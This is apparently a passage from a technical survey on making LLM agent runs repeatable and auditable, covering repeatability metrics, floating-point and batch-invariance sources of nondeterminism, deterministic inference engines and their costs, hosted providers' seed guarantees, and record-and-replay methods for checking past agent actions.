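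*DFAH-Bench* fixed the last problem and tested newer models in July 2026. It measures the share of runs that match the most common result, which can't fall below one third with three runs per case. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this share was 95.1% for decisions, 69.4% for the order of tools, and 51.5% once arguments and results also had to match. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 94.2%, 66.9% and 45.0%. In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order and escalated in all three runs, but the evidence differed. Its search for earlier cases found nothing in one run, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases that had ended in escalation.

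Giving a model fewer choices can make its behaviour more repeatable. Two small models had to make the same four lookups in every case, and they repeated their decisions, final texts, calls and results exactly in all 99 groups of runs with complete records.

These figures all describe what the software recorded, which may not be everything the agent did. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from each of 48 recorded runs and measured agreement again. Agreement was still perfect because every record of a case had lost the same call. Comparing the records with a separate log of completed calls revealed all 48 deletions, while checking for required tools revealed only 24.

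### Whether repeatability is evidence of quality

Better models may be more repeatable. Atil and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and agreement when the prompt included worked examples. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports that models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answered only about 50% to 80% of questions consistently, and that inconsistency was much lower in the three larger models tested.

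If a question has one right answer and a model's answers to it vary, some of them must be wrong, so variation is good evidence of a problem. Consistency is much weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model can repeat a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

*DFAH-Bench* compares the repeatability and accuracy of two gates that had to allow, block or send for review a series of proposed banking actions. The test covered 108 situations, each with a correct answer under explicit rules. One gate used a general language model, and the other used a service that returned only a category and probabilities. The category service was more repeatable, with 98.7% agreement against 93.1%, so anyone choosing by repeatability would have picked it. But it followed the rules in only 54.5% of its decisions, against 82.6% for the language model, and it was wrong all three times in 46 situations,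 against nine for the language model.

Han found that repeatability can improve as a system gets worse. In Study 2, between 1 and 50 agents passed reports along a chain, and only the last one gave a verdict. All used the same small model, and the 32 invented cases covered credit, trading, money laundering and investment portfolios. Han ran each case five times and measured the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. This share fell from 0.912 with one agent to 0.750 with five, then rose to 0.875 with forty.

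The rise looks like a recovery, but the system had become worse at telling cases apart. Han measures this with a score based on entropy. If $q_a$ is the share of cases in which action $a$ was the most common verdict, and $L$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$D = \frac{-\sum_a q_a \ln q_a}{\ln L}$$

The score is 0 if every case gets the same verdict and 1 if the cases are spread evenly over the possible verdicts. For the invented cases, Han averages the score over the four types of decision. This average fell from 0.336 with five agents to 0.086 with forty, though no complete trace ever repeated. With forty agents, the system escalated all eight money-laundering cases, some of which a single agent had cleared.

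With the temperature set to zero, a single agent and a chain of ten agents each repeated their own verdicts perfectly, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. If each case has one right verdict, at least one of them was wrong in each of the other 16.

Study 4 used 32 real credit applications. A chain of fifty agents built on the small model denied 30 of them, while a chain built on a larger model referred 30 to a person. $D$ is 0.213 for both chains. A reader could not tell from their repeatability scores, 0.744 and 0.831, that both had nearly stopped distinguishing between applicants.

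Han attributes the collapse to the architecture, but the evidence is mixed. On the real applications, the small model approved everyone even when it worked alone, and a chain of two agents distinguished between applicants much better. Longer chains also had more agents side by side and more text to read, so the study can't isolate the effect of length. High repeatability doesn't always come with a collapse, either. At a temperature of zero, a chain of ten scored 0.981 for repeatability while denying 15 applicants, referring 15 and approving two.

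The repeatability score and $D$ together still don't measure quality. A program that picked a verdict from the last digit of the application number would be perfectly repeatable and could score close to 1 for differentiation. Finding out whether the verdicts are right requires comparing them with the applicants' circumstances and the lender's rules.

### Whether checking needs determinism

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that asking whether two runs produce identical outputs is the wrong place to start. They would ask which differences affect what happens next. Let $\pi$ be a function that keeps only the properties of a result that later steps use. Two results $y$ and $y'$ are equivalent for the process if

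$$\pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

For a refund, $\pi$ might keep the order, amount, recipient and approval, and drop the wording of the message. The agent may then reach its result in any way, as long as a fixed check accepts the result before it takes effect. Mandl and colleagues add that the check must come before any irreversible effect, so the shop would have to check a refund before paying it.

This means many checks don't need determinism, but somebody has to choose $\pi$. If $\pi$ leaves out the message to the customer, a run that pays correctly is equivalent to one that pays correctly and also promises another $500.

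Other claims concern how often something happens, for example that the agent requests approval in at least 99% of cases like these. A verifier can check this by sampling, and about 300 randomly chosen cases without a failure would support it at 95% confidence. The agent doesn't need to be deterministic for this. If it is, running one case 300 times with the same seed gives only one observation, which a careless verifier could mistake for 300, so the sample needs 300 different cases.

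A stable average can also hide changes in individual cases. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes instead of writing it token by token. When one setting changed, a model's accuracy on a set of everyday reasoning questions had a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points, but the rate of disagreement over which questions it got right was 6.6%. These changes may not matter to somebody comparing models, but they would matter to a customer whose refund changed from approved to refused.

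Sampling can't settle a claim about one past run. Even if the agent requests approval in 999 of 1,000 new runs, it could still have made the payment on order 4417 without requesting it. The verifier needs a trustworthy record from that day, whether or not the model is deterministic.

Determinism matters when the verifier has to regenerate the model's output, because without it a mismatch could mean either that somebody altered the record or that the computer rounded differently. Suppose an altered record never matches. If honest records also fail to match half the time, a mismatch only doubles the odds that somebody altered the record. If honest records fail to match 2% of the time, a mismatch multiplies those odds by 50. If re-execution is bitwise identical, an honest record always matches, so a single mismatch proves that either the record or the claim about which model and settings produced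 it is false.

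## Making a language model give exactly the same output

Regenerated output can match a record exactly only if the scores behind each token stay the same between runs. Researchers have traced most of the variation to how servers add numbers, and since 2025 several groups have built systems that return the same bits every time.

### Why the order of addition matters

Language models use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets their size. A computer that keeps three digits can store 1,230 and 23.4 exactly, but it has to round their sum, 1,253.4, to 1,250.

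Because the computer rounds after every addition, the total can depend on the order. For example, 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4 is exactly 1,012. Adding from left to right, the computer gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. The same happens with the next two fours, so the total is 1,000. If the computer adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again rounds to 1,000, but the second gives 8. The total is then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

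More precise formats have the same problem on a smaller scale. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He had a computer add eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders. The computer produced 102 different totals, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero.

In a language model, such errors matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied, as in the example from Yuan and colleagues.

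### How server load changes the order

When Horace He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), every result was identical. He argues that the variation in language models' output is wrongly attributed to the GPU's many cores working at once, with the order of addition depending on which core finishes first. Some GPU programs do let each core add its share to a common total as soon as it is ready, but the programs that compute a model's output normally don't.

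A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same outputs, but a customer controls only one of those requests. The server processes several requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Its kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU) divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can produce different outputs.

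*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cores and rows of four numbers. If there is one row, each core adds up half of it so that neither sits idle, and the kernel then combines the two sums. If there are four rows, each core adds up whole rows from left to right. With the numbers above, the same row would total 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one.

He tested the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights are public. He sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, the model gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 outputs and "New York City" in the other eight.

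Both versions are true, but this kind of variation can also change what an agent does. *BLOCKLOCK* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 188 queries from a function-calling benchmark. For two of them, the model requested a different call when only the shape of the batch changed. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load on SGLang, a widely used engine (a program that runs a model for many users at once). The text from a 30-billion-parameter model changed on 790 problems, and its final answer changed on 33.

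Server load isn't the only cause of varying output. Qi and colleagues found that a standard attention kernel on an H100 GPU gave varying results even when the server handled one request at a time. At step 280 of one reply, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens. The variation disappeared when they switched that kernel off.

### Giving every sum a fixed order

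He's remedy is batch invariance, the property that a request's output does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Kernels that process each number separately generally have this property already, so the changes are needed in normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in which the model adds numbers together.

Normalisation rescales a token's list of numbers according to their typical size, so the kernel must add up their squares. One core can do this for one token. If there are more tokens than cores, each core handles several in turn, and the order within each sum stays the same. If there are fewer tokens than cores, a fast kernel would divide each sum among several cores, which changes the order. The simplest remedy is to leave the spare cores idle. This may not slow the model much, because small batches run quickly anyway.

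In matrix multiplication, each core computes one rectangular tile of the result. When the batch is small, standard libraries may use smaller tiles or split up the sums that produce each tile. He's kernel uses a single configuration for every batch size and was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger slowdown on a matrix from an 8-billion-parameter model, where He's kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and cuBLAS at 527 trillion.

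Attention is harder. It lets the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The server stores numbers called keys and values for each earlier token in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The attention kernel adds up contributions from the whole cache, which grows with the text. When the model writes one token at a time, there is little other work to run in parallel, so the kernel has to split this sum among several cores to be fast enough.

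The usual method works out how many pieces would keep the GPU busy and divides the cache evenly into that many. A cache of 1,000 entries might be split into four pieces of 250. On a busier server it might be split into two pieces of 500, which would change the order of addition. He fixes the size of the pieces instead. If the size is 256, 1,000 entries always give three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

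The kernel must also process old and new entries as a single sequence. Suppose it works in blocks of 32, and there are 80 entries in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it uses five blocks, three for the cached entries and two for the new ones, whereas all 128 entries together would fill exactly four. He's version writes the new entries into the cache before attention begins, so the blocks always start in the same places.

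With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

### What batch invariance leaves out

Besides the batch size, a server can vary how it processes each request. It first reads the prompt (prefill), then writes the reply one token at a time (decoding). It may read a long prompt in several chunks so that other customers don't have to wait. It may also keep the KV cache from an earlier request and reuse it when a new prompt begins with the same text, or discard it when memory runs short.

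Cache reuse is common with agents because many harnesses resend the conversation at every step. When the refund agent decides on the payment in call c4, the server may still have the cache from the earlier calls or may have to recompute it. A verifier who has the full text of the reply would also prefer to process it all at once, as in prefill, which is far faster than generating it again token by token. In either case, the scores match only if the two methods add numbers in the same order.

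*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested all these variations on two popular engines, SGLang and vLLM, which both have a mode for repeatable output. Each test compared two complete lists of next-token scores and counted a match only if every bit was the same. The table gives the number of matches for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, with two families of attention kernel, FA3 and Triton. The last row is for Vosti, the engine that Qin and colleagues built.

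| Engine and mode | Different batches (of 296) | Different prompt chunks (of 90) | Prefill against decoding (of 384) | Reused cache (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, standard | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
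| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

The results depend heavily on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four special configurations matched every time. The fourth, SGLang with Triton kernels, matched in every test with different batches and chunks. But it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between prefill and decoding, so it would have been nearly useless to a verifier who checked replies by prefill.

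Qin and colleagues found the causes of some of the mismatches. SGLang's Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decoding. Gemma limits some of its attention to a window of recent tokens, and FA3 uses the longest text in the batch to determine whether to apply that window. This choice also affects how FA3 divides its sums, so a long request from one customer can change another customer's scores. Qin and colleagues say the mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, because batch invariance in one kernel configuration doesn't imply repeatability across chunks or cached text.

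A request's random draws can also change with the other requests in its batch if the server uses one generator for the whole batch. SGLang therefore derives each draw from the request's own seed. Even so, Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs in SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

### Proving that a whole engine is repeatable

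Vosti includes a formal definition of deterministic inference, where "inference" means running a trained model. The definition fixes a configuration $W$, which includes the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. For each request, it considers the sequence of outputs, each consisting of the exact list of scores and the chosen token.

Take any two executions of the engine under $W$, and a request from each with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state (the state that determines the random draws). If their output sequences are $V_1$ and $V_2$, the engine is deterministic if it is always true that

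$$V_1 \preceq V_2 \quad \text{or} \quad V_2 \preceq V_1$$

where $\preceq$ means "is the beginning of". One execution may stop earlier than the other, but the outputs must agree for as long as both continue. Batches, chunks and caches don't appear in the definition, so the engine may handle them in any way that leaves the outputs alone. Correctness doesn't appear either, so an engine that returned the same meaningless scores and token every time would qualify.

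The proof that Vosti satisfies the definition rests on an invariant about the KV cache. Every stored entry must equal, bit for bit, the value that the engine would compute for the same text if the cache were empty:

$$\text{cache}[p] = f(W, t_0, t_1, \ldots, t_p)$$

Here $t_0$ to $t_p$ are the tokens up to position $p$. To preserve the invariant, Vosti reuses an entry only after comparing the tokens themselves, not just their hashes (short numerical fingerprints of the text), because two different texts can have the same hash. The engine also never overwrites an entry that several requests share.

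The first layer of the proof covers the part of the engine that schedules requests and manages the cache. Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs, confirms that every step preserves the invariant, assuming that a kernel's result for a request depends only on that request's input. The scores then depend only on the configuration and the text so far. Under the same configuration, two requests with the same text therefore get the same scores. If their sampler states also match, they get the same next token, so their texts still match at the start of the next step.

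The second layer justifies the assumption about kernels. A separate program proves that a kernel applies the same operations to the same numbers in the same order, whether it processes a request in a batch or alone. The program doesn't have to calculate rounding errors, since these will be the same in both cases.

Qin and colleagues still assume that the compiler and GPU work correctly and that the kernel results are translated correctly into the form Verus uses. They also assume that certain numbers in the attention calculation stay finite, which the engine doesn't check while it runs. Vosti matched in all 784 comparisons on each of seven models (5,488 in total), but these tests can't cover every case. The proof has almost 65,000 lines, compared with about 14,000 for the engine and model code it covers. It applies only to a single GPU and doesn't extend to mixture-of-experts models, a common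 design for large models in which each token passes through only some parts of the network.

### What exact repetition costs

To measure how much the first batch-invariant kernels slowed generation, He had an 8-billion-parameter model write 1,000 short texts on one GPU. vLLM took 26 seconds with its standard settings and 55 seconds with the new kernels. An improved attention kernel cut the 55 seconds to 42. Since then, several groups have looked for ways to keep the fast standard kernels.

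Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request when only a few need identical output. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens in the usual fast way, then checks them in groups of a fixed size so that the check always adds numbers in the same order. Suppose the fast method wrote "refund the order" and the check gives "refund this". The server keeps "refund", replaces "the" with "this", discards "order" and continues from there. It also replaces the cache entries with those from the check, and customers see only checked tokens. The method is efficient because the check rarely changes a token. In a test with 350 requests, hundreds of tokens typically matched before the first difference.

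CoRun relies on a weaker property called position invariance, which most standard kernels have. A request gets the same result anywhere in a batch as long as the batch's shape stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone and, in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, padded every decoding batch to 256 places with dummy entries. This padding wastes computation when the server has few requests. With only one real request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when there were more than 64 places to fill.

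BlockLock processes several prompts together, giving each a row of fixed width in a batch of fixed size. The batch therefore keeps the same shape when the other requests in it change. The extra time this takes depends on how much of the rows is left empty. Qi and colleagues usually found it small, but it was 43.5% for one group of four code-editing requests.

Detent is based on the observation that many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own. The load affects the output because the engine uses it to choose kernels and their settings. Xin and colleagues analyse the code that makes this choice to find the smallest set of values that must stay constant. They found six for one of their two main models and nine for the other. They then search the permitted values for those that run fastest under the expected traffic.

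| System | What the test measures | Standard engine | New system | Existing deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He's kernels | Time to write 1,000 short texts | 26 s | 42–55 s | none |
| LLM-42 | Tokens per second for 11 requests, one of which must be repeatable | 931 | 911 | 415 (SGLang) |
| CoRun | Time for one decoding step with 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 32.6 ms | 88.4 ms (vLLM) |
| BlockLock | Time for four requests with 64 output tokens each, relative to standard | 1 | 1.05–1.07 | more than 2 (vLLM) |
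| Detent | Time per output token on four GPUs, relative to standard | 1 | 1.04–1.17 | 1.67–10.3 (both engines) |

Each group measured its own system, and the models, traffic and engine versions differ, so the table doesn't rank the systems. CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode, depending on the model and the requests. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes.

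The groups have also tested each other's methods, with mixed results. Gond and colleagues found that even when every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode under the same requirement. They also had to discard far more tokens with a mixture-of-experts model, about 45% of those the fast method generated. Qi and colleagues reported that a version of CoRun took more than three times as long as BlockLock, but they ran it with four requests in 256 places, which is close to its worst case.

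Detent's figures are averages over several levels of load, with separate tuning for each level. Without tuning, it took up to 3.3 times as long. With settings tuned for chat, it took up to 4.17 times as long on scientific documents as with settings tuned for those documents. The most extreme figures for the existing modes come from runs in which requests arrived faster than the server could handle them, so the queue kept growing. In two tests at loads that each system could sustain, the existing modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. If Detent performs as well elsewhere, speed is no longer a strong reason for an operator with its own servers to give up exact repetition.

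### What has to stay the same

All these guarantees apply only within one deployment. CoRun's, for example, assumes the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs. A new software version may divide a sum differently, which can change the rounding. Similarly, four GPUs that each add up a quarter of a sum can round differently from two that each add up half. Xin and colleagues mention kernels whose results don't depend on the number of GPUs, but their system doesn't include them.

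Detent's tuned settings must also stay the same to guarantee the same output. Xin and colleagues used one set of settings for light traffic and another for heavy traffic, and the two can produce different text because they divide the attention sum differently. An operator that retunes its server can therefore become unable to reproduce older outputs, even if the model and hardware haven't changed.

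In some models, requests also affect each other in ways that a fixed order of addition can't prevent. Qin and colleagues point out that parts of some mixture-of-experts models accept only a limited number of tokens at a time, so other customers' tokens can fill the available places. According to Xin and colleagues, some compressed number formats scale all the values in a batch by a common factor that depends on every request in the batch.

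To regenerate call c4 a year later, the shop would need the prompt, the sampler state, the weights, the engine and its settings, and GPUs of the same type in the same arrangement. Logging only the model's name and the seed would not be enough.

### Whether hosted services offer it

Many operators use a model that runs on another company's servers, so they can't choose the kernels. No provider of a leading hosted model appears to guarantee bitwise identical output. Anthropic warns in its documentation that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of zero. Google Cloud's *adjust parameter values* says only that the model makes a "best effort" to return the same response when the seed is fixed.

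OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, a guide from 2023, makes a similar promise. The service returns a fingerprint with each output, and the fingerprint changes when OpenAI reconfigures its servers. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, outputs "will mostly be identical". Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models, and its *reproducible output* warns that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint match. OpenAI seems to have since moved away from the feature. According to *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, the company has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of a newer one.

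Most of these documents date from before 2026, and a provider could have introduced a guarantee since then. *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored*, a June 2026 post on the developer blog tianpan.co, is the most recent evidence, and it still found no hosted provider that sold exact repeatability. Large providers could build the technology. Qin and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for its V4 model, although this internal use does not guarantee customers bit-identical output.

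For now, an operator that needs to reproduce outputs exactly has to run a model with public weights on servers whose configuration it controls. An operator that uses a hosted model has to save each output, because it can't count on getting the same one again.

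## Recording and replaying a whole run

If the shop has saved every output of its model, it can reconstruct a run without calling the model. An engineer starts the harness again, and a program called a replayer supplies the saved output wherever the harness would have called the model. Replay therefore works even if the model can give different outputs for the same input.

Such a model wouldn't be enough either, because tool results, clock readings and other people's actions can still change. If the shop ran the refund agent again on order 4417, the first lookup would now return an earlier refund of $100, so the model's input would differ from the second call onwards. A replayer has to supply everything that came from outside as it was in the original run.

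### Roots in debugging and crash recovery

The method comes from tools for debugging ordinary programs. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, which began as a way to debug Mozilla's Firefox browser. Because processors are mostly deterministic, rr can reproduce a run by recording everything that enters the program from outside and feeding the same values back in when the program runs again. It records these inputs where they pass from the operating system to the program, including files, network data and the time. During replay, rr copies the recorded file contents into the program's memory instead of opening the files, and the program computes the same values as before.

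*R2*, an earlier tool from Guo, Wang and colleagues, put the recording boundary at selected functions inside the program, which is closer to what agents need. The refund agent's harness calls one function to query the model and another to pay a refund, so a recorder can wrap those functions and ignore the operating system.

Some companies use replay to recover from crashes. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* follows a program that takes a pizza order, waits 30 minutes and sends the bill. If the computer crashes partway through, another fetches the recorded history and reruns the code from the beginning. It reuses the stored results of finished tasks instead of repeating them, then resumes normal execution where the history ends. If the refund agent's server crashed just after step 4, its replacement would read payment P-501 from the history and go on to send the message.

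### Replaying the refund step by step

For the refund agent, the procedure could work as follows:

1. Before the run, the recorder saves the customer's message, the instructions, the tool list, the memory and the version of the harness.
2. At every boundary, it saves the request, the result and their position in the run.
3. To replay the run, an engineer starts the same version of the harness from the saved starting state.
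4. When the harness reaches a boundary, the replayer intercepts the request and compares it with the record for that position. If they match, it returns the recorded result. Otherwise, it stops and reports the difference.
5. At the end, the replayer compares the final state with the original one.

In the run on order 4417, the harness builds the prompt for call c1, and the replayer returns `look_up_order(4417)`. The harness extracts the order number and calls the database, but the replayer returns the recorded price and delivery date. At step 3, approval A-83 arrives immediately but keeps its original time of 10:09:40, so the harness calculates the same seven-minute wait. At step 4, the replayer returns "Payment P-501 complete" and no money moves. The harness actually adds $100 to its running total, and the engineer can pause it there to inspect values that the trace doesn't show.

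*Repair or Resample?* (2026), which applies this method to groups of agents, matches requests by both position and content. Matching by content alone can return the wrong result. If the agent looks up order 4417 before and after the payment, the two requests are identical but the results differ.

### When a replay is sound

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) sets out conditions under which a replay must end the same way as the original run. It describes a run by a contract that states what the agent may do, a trace, and a replay context. The context holds the model and policy versions, the memory, the random seeds, and the inputs captured at each event.

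Their proof goes through the run one step at a time. The replay starts in the recorded initial state. If its state matches the recording at a given step, and everything else the step depends on also matches, deterministic software must produce the same next state. The replay therefore matches the recording at every step to the end. The proof requires an intact trace with its events in a fixed order, software that is deterministic (it always computes the same result from the same inputs), and a complete declaration of what each step depends on.

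Rhodes and Kang sort dependencies into three classes. Pure deterministic ones, such as adding $100 to a total, need no recording because the harness can recompute them. The operator can save a snapshot of others, such as the order record or policy version 7. The guarantee doesn't cover the third class, changeable inputs that nobody captured.

The theorem is close to a definition of determinism, so most of the difficulty is in declaring every dependency. Rhodes and Kang show that no check of the trace can establish that every dependency has been declared. They construct a system that reads a hidden value, passes every check on its declared inputs and still diverges on replay. They represent the risk of an undeclared dependency as a probability, $\epsilon_{\text{dep}}$, which the operator has to keep low, but they don't measure it. They stress that a replay is consistent only with the recorded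 context, and the outside world may have changed since.

### One unrecorded clock reading

Suppose the harness checks whether the order is still within the 30-day refund period and adds a line with the result to the prompt for call c2. It reads the server's clock directly, so the recorder doesn't capture the reading. The original run took place three days after delivery, so the prompt included the line "within the refund period".

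An engineer who replays the run six months later gets "outside the refund period". The prompt no longer matches the record, so the replay stops at c2 although nobody has altered anything. If the harness had requested the time through the recorder, it would have received the original date during the replay.

The fault is also easy to miss, because every replay succeeds for the first 27 days after the run, while the order is still within the period. Temporal gives a similar example in which a program waits four hours if a random number is at least 50. The number is 84 in the original run and 14 in the replay, so the replay skips the wait and stops because its next command doesn't match the history. A replay that happened to draw 60 would have passed.

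O'Callahan and colleagues had the same problem while building rr. Small errors changed the program's state slightly but caused no visible difference until much later, so the team added many internal checks to catch a divergence near its source.

### Strict and permissive replay

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) presents ActiveGraph, a system that computes an agent's state entirely from a log of events. Under its rules, the agent's code may read the clock, draw random numbers or contact outside services only through the system, which records the results. The software doesn't enforce these rules in advance, but one of its two replay modes can expose violations.

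Permissive mode, the default, rebuilds the state from the logged events. If an engineer has since edited a prompt, the new request doesn't match any recorded one, so the software calls the model again and adds the reply as a new event. Strict mode runs the agent's code again, compares each event with the log and stops at the first difference. Code that reads the clock directly fails only in strict mode.

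A reviewer who wants to check a past run should therefore use strict mode, since a permissive replay may mix old outputs with new ones. A successful strict replay does not prove that the run is reproducible, although Nakajima says it does. The refund harness would pass a strict replay on any of the first 27 days, because the event contains only the words "within the refund period". Repeating the replay with the server's clock set a year ahead would reveal the fault.

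ActiveGraph includes an example in which an agent researches three companies. Each run produces 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two runs produced byte-identical logs. Both runs took their responses from files supplied with the software, so they tested the replay machinery but not the recording of a live model.

### Recording at the network

The developer of the refund agent would have to route every boundary through the recorder and could forget one. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that avoids this problem by sitting between the agent and the network. It records all external calls, then replays the recorded responses while blocking network access. In 250 replays across five workloads, every replay fully matched its recording, and the median time per step fell by 98.3% because the agent no longer waited for outside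 services.

On the *agrepl* project's web page, Taiwrash calls replay "a lookup, not a re-execution". This is true of the calls, but the agent's own code still runs. A network recorder also can't capture the time the agent reads from the computer's own clock or a random number it generates locally, so the refund harness with the hidden clock reading could still diverge.

### Running new code on an old run

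After a failure, an engineer usually wants to know whether a repair would have prevented it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) develops a partial form of replay to answer this question. The engineer chooses which boundaries run live with new code, and the replayer serves the others from the record.

In one test incident, a refund tool paid an amount based on the order number, such as $4,417 for order 4417. The repair is a cap on refunds. In the test, the replayer returns the model's original request for the faulty refund, and the repaired tool actually runs in a test environment. The test passes if the cap blocks the payment.

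Chawla and Koul built six such incidents, each with a model call, a tool call and a second model call. Their tests rejected the faulty code and accepted the repair in all six. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "at least". The tests detected 51 of them, while a baseline that returned the recorded result at every boundary detected none.

The tests missed 141 changes, but none of these let the recorded unsafe action through. In 110 cases, the change made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught it. The other 31 affected only details that the tests ignored on purpose, such as a status label. The baseline was bound to score zero because it never ran the tools. An ordinary test that called each tool with the recorded arguments would probably have caught many of the same changes, but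 Chawla and Koul didn't compare their method with one.

Their models were also simulated. If the new cap refuses the payment, the model's next input contains a refusal that it never received in the original run, so the recording has no reply to it. Chawla and Koul ran the second model call live, but their simulated model always gave the same answer, which hides the difficulty that a real model's answer might vary.

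Other researchers state the limits of replay explicitly. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) accepts a replay with a changed rule only if the recording covers everything the new path needs. *PACE* (2026), which presents a system for controlling agents' tool use, classes any test that calls the model again as a non-deterministic replication and reports it separately. Khatchadourian adds that a tester needs a rule for requests without a recorded match, since an agent may make different requests the second time.

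Chronicle also checks only how many times the agent crosses each named boundary, not the order of the crossings. If new code paid the refund before requesting approval, the agent would still cross each boundary once and this check would pass.

### Replaying the gate instead of the agent

Some systems leave the model and most of the harness out of the replay and recompute only the gate's rulings. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, converts each proposed action $A$ to a standard form, so that two requests with the same fields in a different order count as the same action. The gate then computes a decision $d$ from the action, the policy $P$ and the state of the system $S$:

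$$d = \text{Eval}(A, P, S)$$

In one example, an agent proposes to send an email, and the gate refers it to a person under version 12 of the policy. A replay with the same three inputs gives the same decision, but under a stricter policy the gate refuses the email. The shop could replay last month's refund decisions to see which refunds a new $30 limit would have stopped, without calling the model or paying anyone. Fatmi tried this on past actions and found that a stricter policy reversed some decisions, but doesn't report how many.

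In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) similarly treat the model as an unreliable source of proposals. Their gate checks each proposal against a policy and the model's stated reason against measurements. If an agent proposes shutting down a server because of high load, for example, the gate looks up the load. They replayed all 7,500 actions that the gate had approved in a simulated workload, and every replay reproduced the action the system had executed.

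That result is weaker than it sounds, because the record of each step already contains the executed action. The record holds only a hash of the measurements the gate used, and Fatmi's sample record holds only a hash of the state. A hash can confirm that a saved copy is the right one, but nobody can recover the original data from it, so the operator has to keep the data as well.

Replaying the harness, the gate or the model answers different questions about the $100 payment:

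| What the reviewer runs again | What this can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The harness, with the model's recorded outputs | How the harness arrived at the payment, and whether a fault in its code caused a second one | Whether the model would request the payment again |
| The gate | Whether policy version 7 allowed $100 with approval A-83, and whether a stricter version would have refused | Why the agent requested the payment, or whether it misled the customer in a message that the gate didn't check |
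| The model | Whether a particular model produces the recorded request from the recorded prompt | Whether the order record in the prompt was accurate |

### Events that happen at the same time

If the agent looks up the order and reads the policy at the same time, either result can arrive first. The harness may add the results to the prompt as they arrive, so the recorder has to save their sequence too.

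rr avoids most of this problem by running only one thread (a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others) at a time and recording when it switches between them. This is slow for programs that do a lot in parallel. In tests by O'Callahan and colleagues, recording a large software build took 7.85 times as long as running it normally, while the other four workloads took between 1.49 and 1.79 times as long. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so it could run much more slowly if the harness made its calls one after another.

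Chronicle doesn't support parallel tool calls. Rhodes and Kang require a fixed order for any two recorded changes to the same resource, such as two refunds on one purchase. They leave open how to order changes by agents that work under separate contracts. A refund that a colleague makes by phone isn't in the trace, so the replayer can reproduce only what the agent saw of it.

### Effects outside the record

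Unlike a full replay, a partial replay can repeat payments if an engineer runs the payment tool live, so the tool must connect to a test account. *Repair or Resample?* therefore guarantees its results only if the engineer resets, isolates or restores any outside state that matters.

Guo, Wang and colleagues identified another difficulty for R2, which is that a tool can do more than return a result. Suppose `pay_refund` saves a receipt as a file, and the harness attaches that file to the message at step 5. The replayer returns "Payment P-501 complete" without running the tool, so the receipt doesn't exist and the replay fails. The recorder has to save the file or treat reading it as another boundary.

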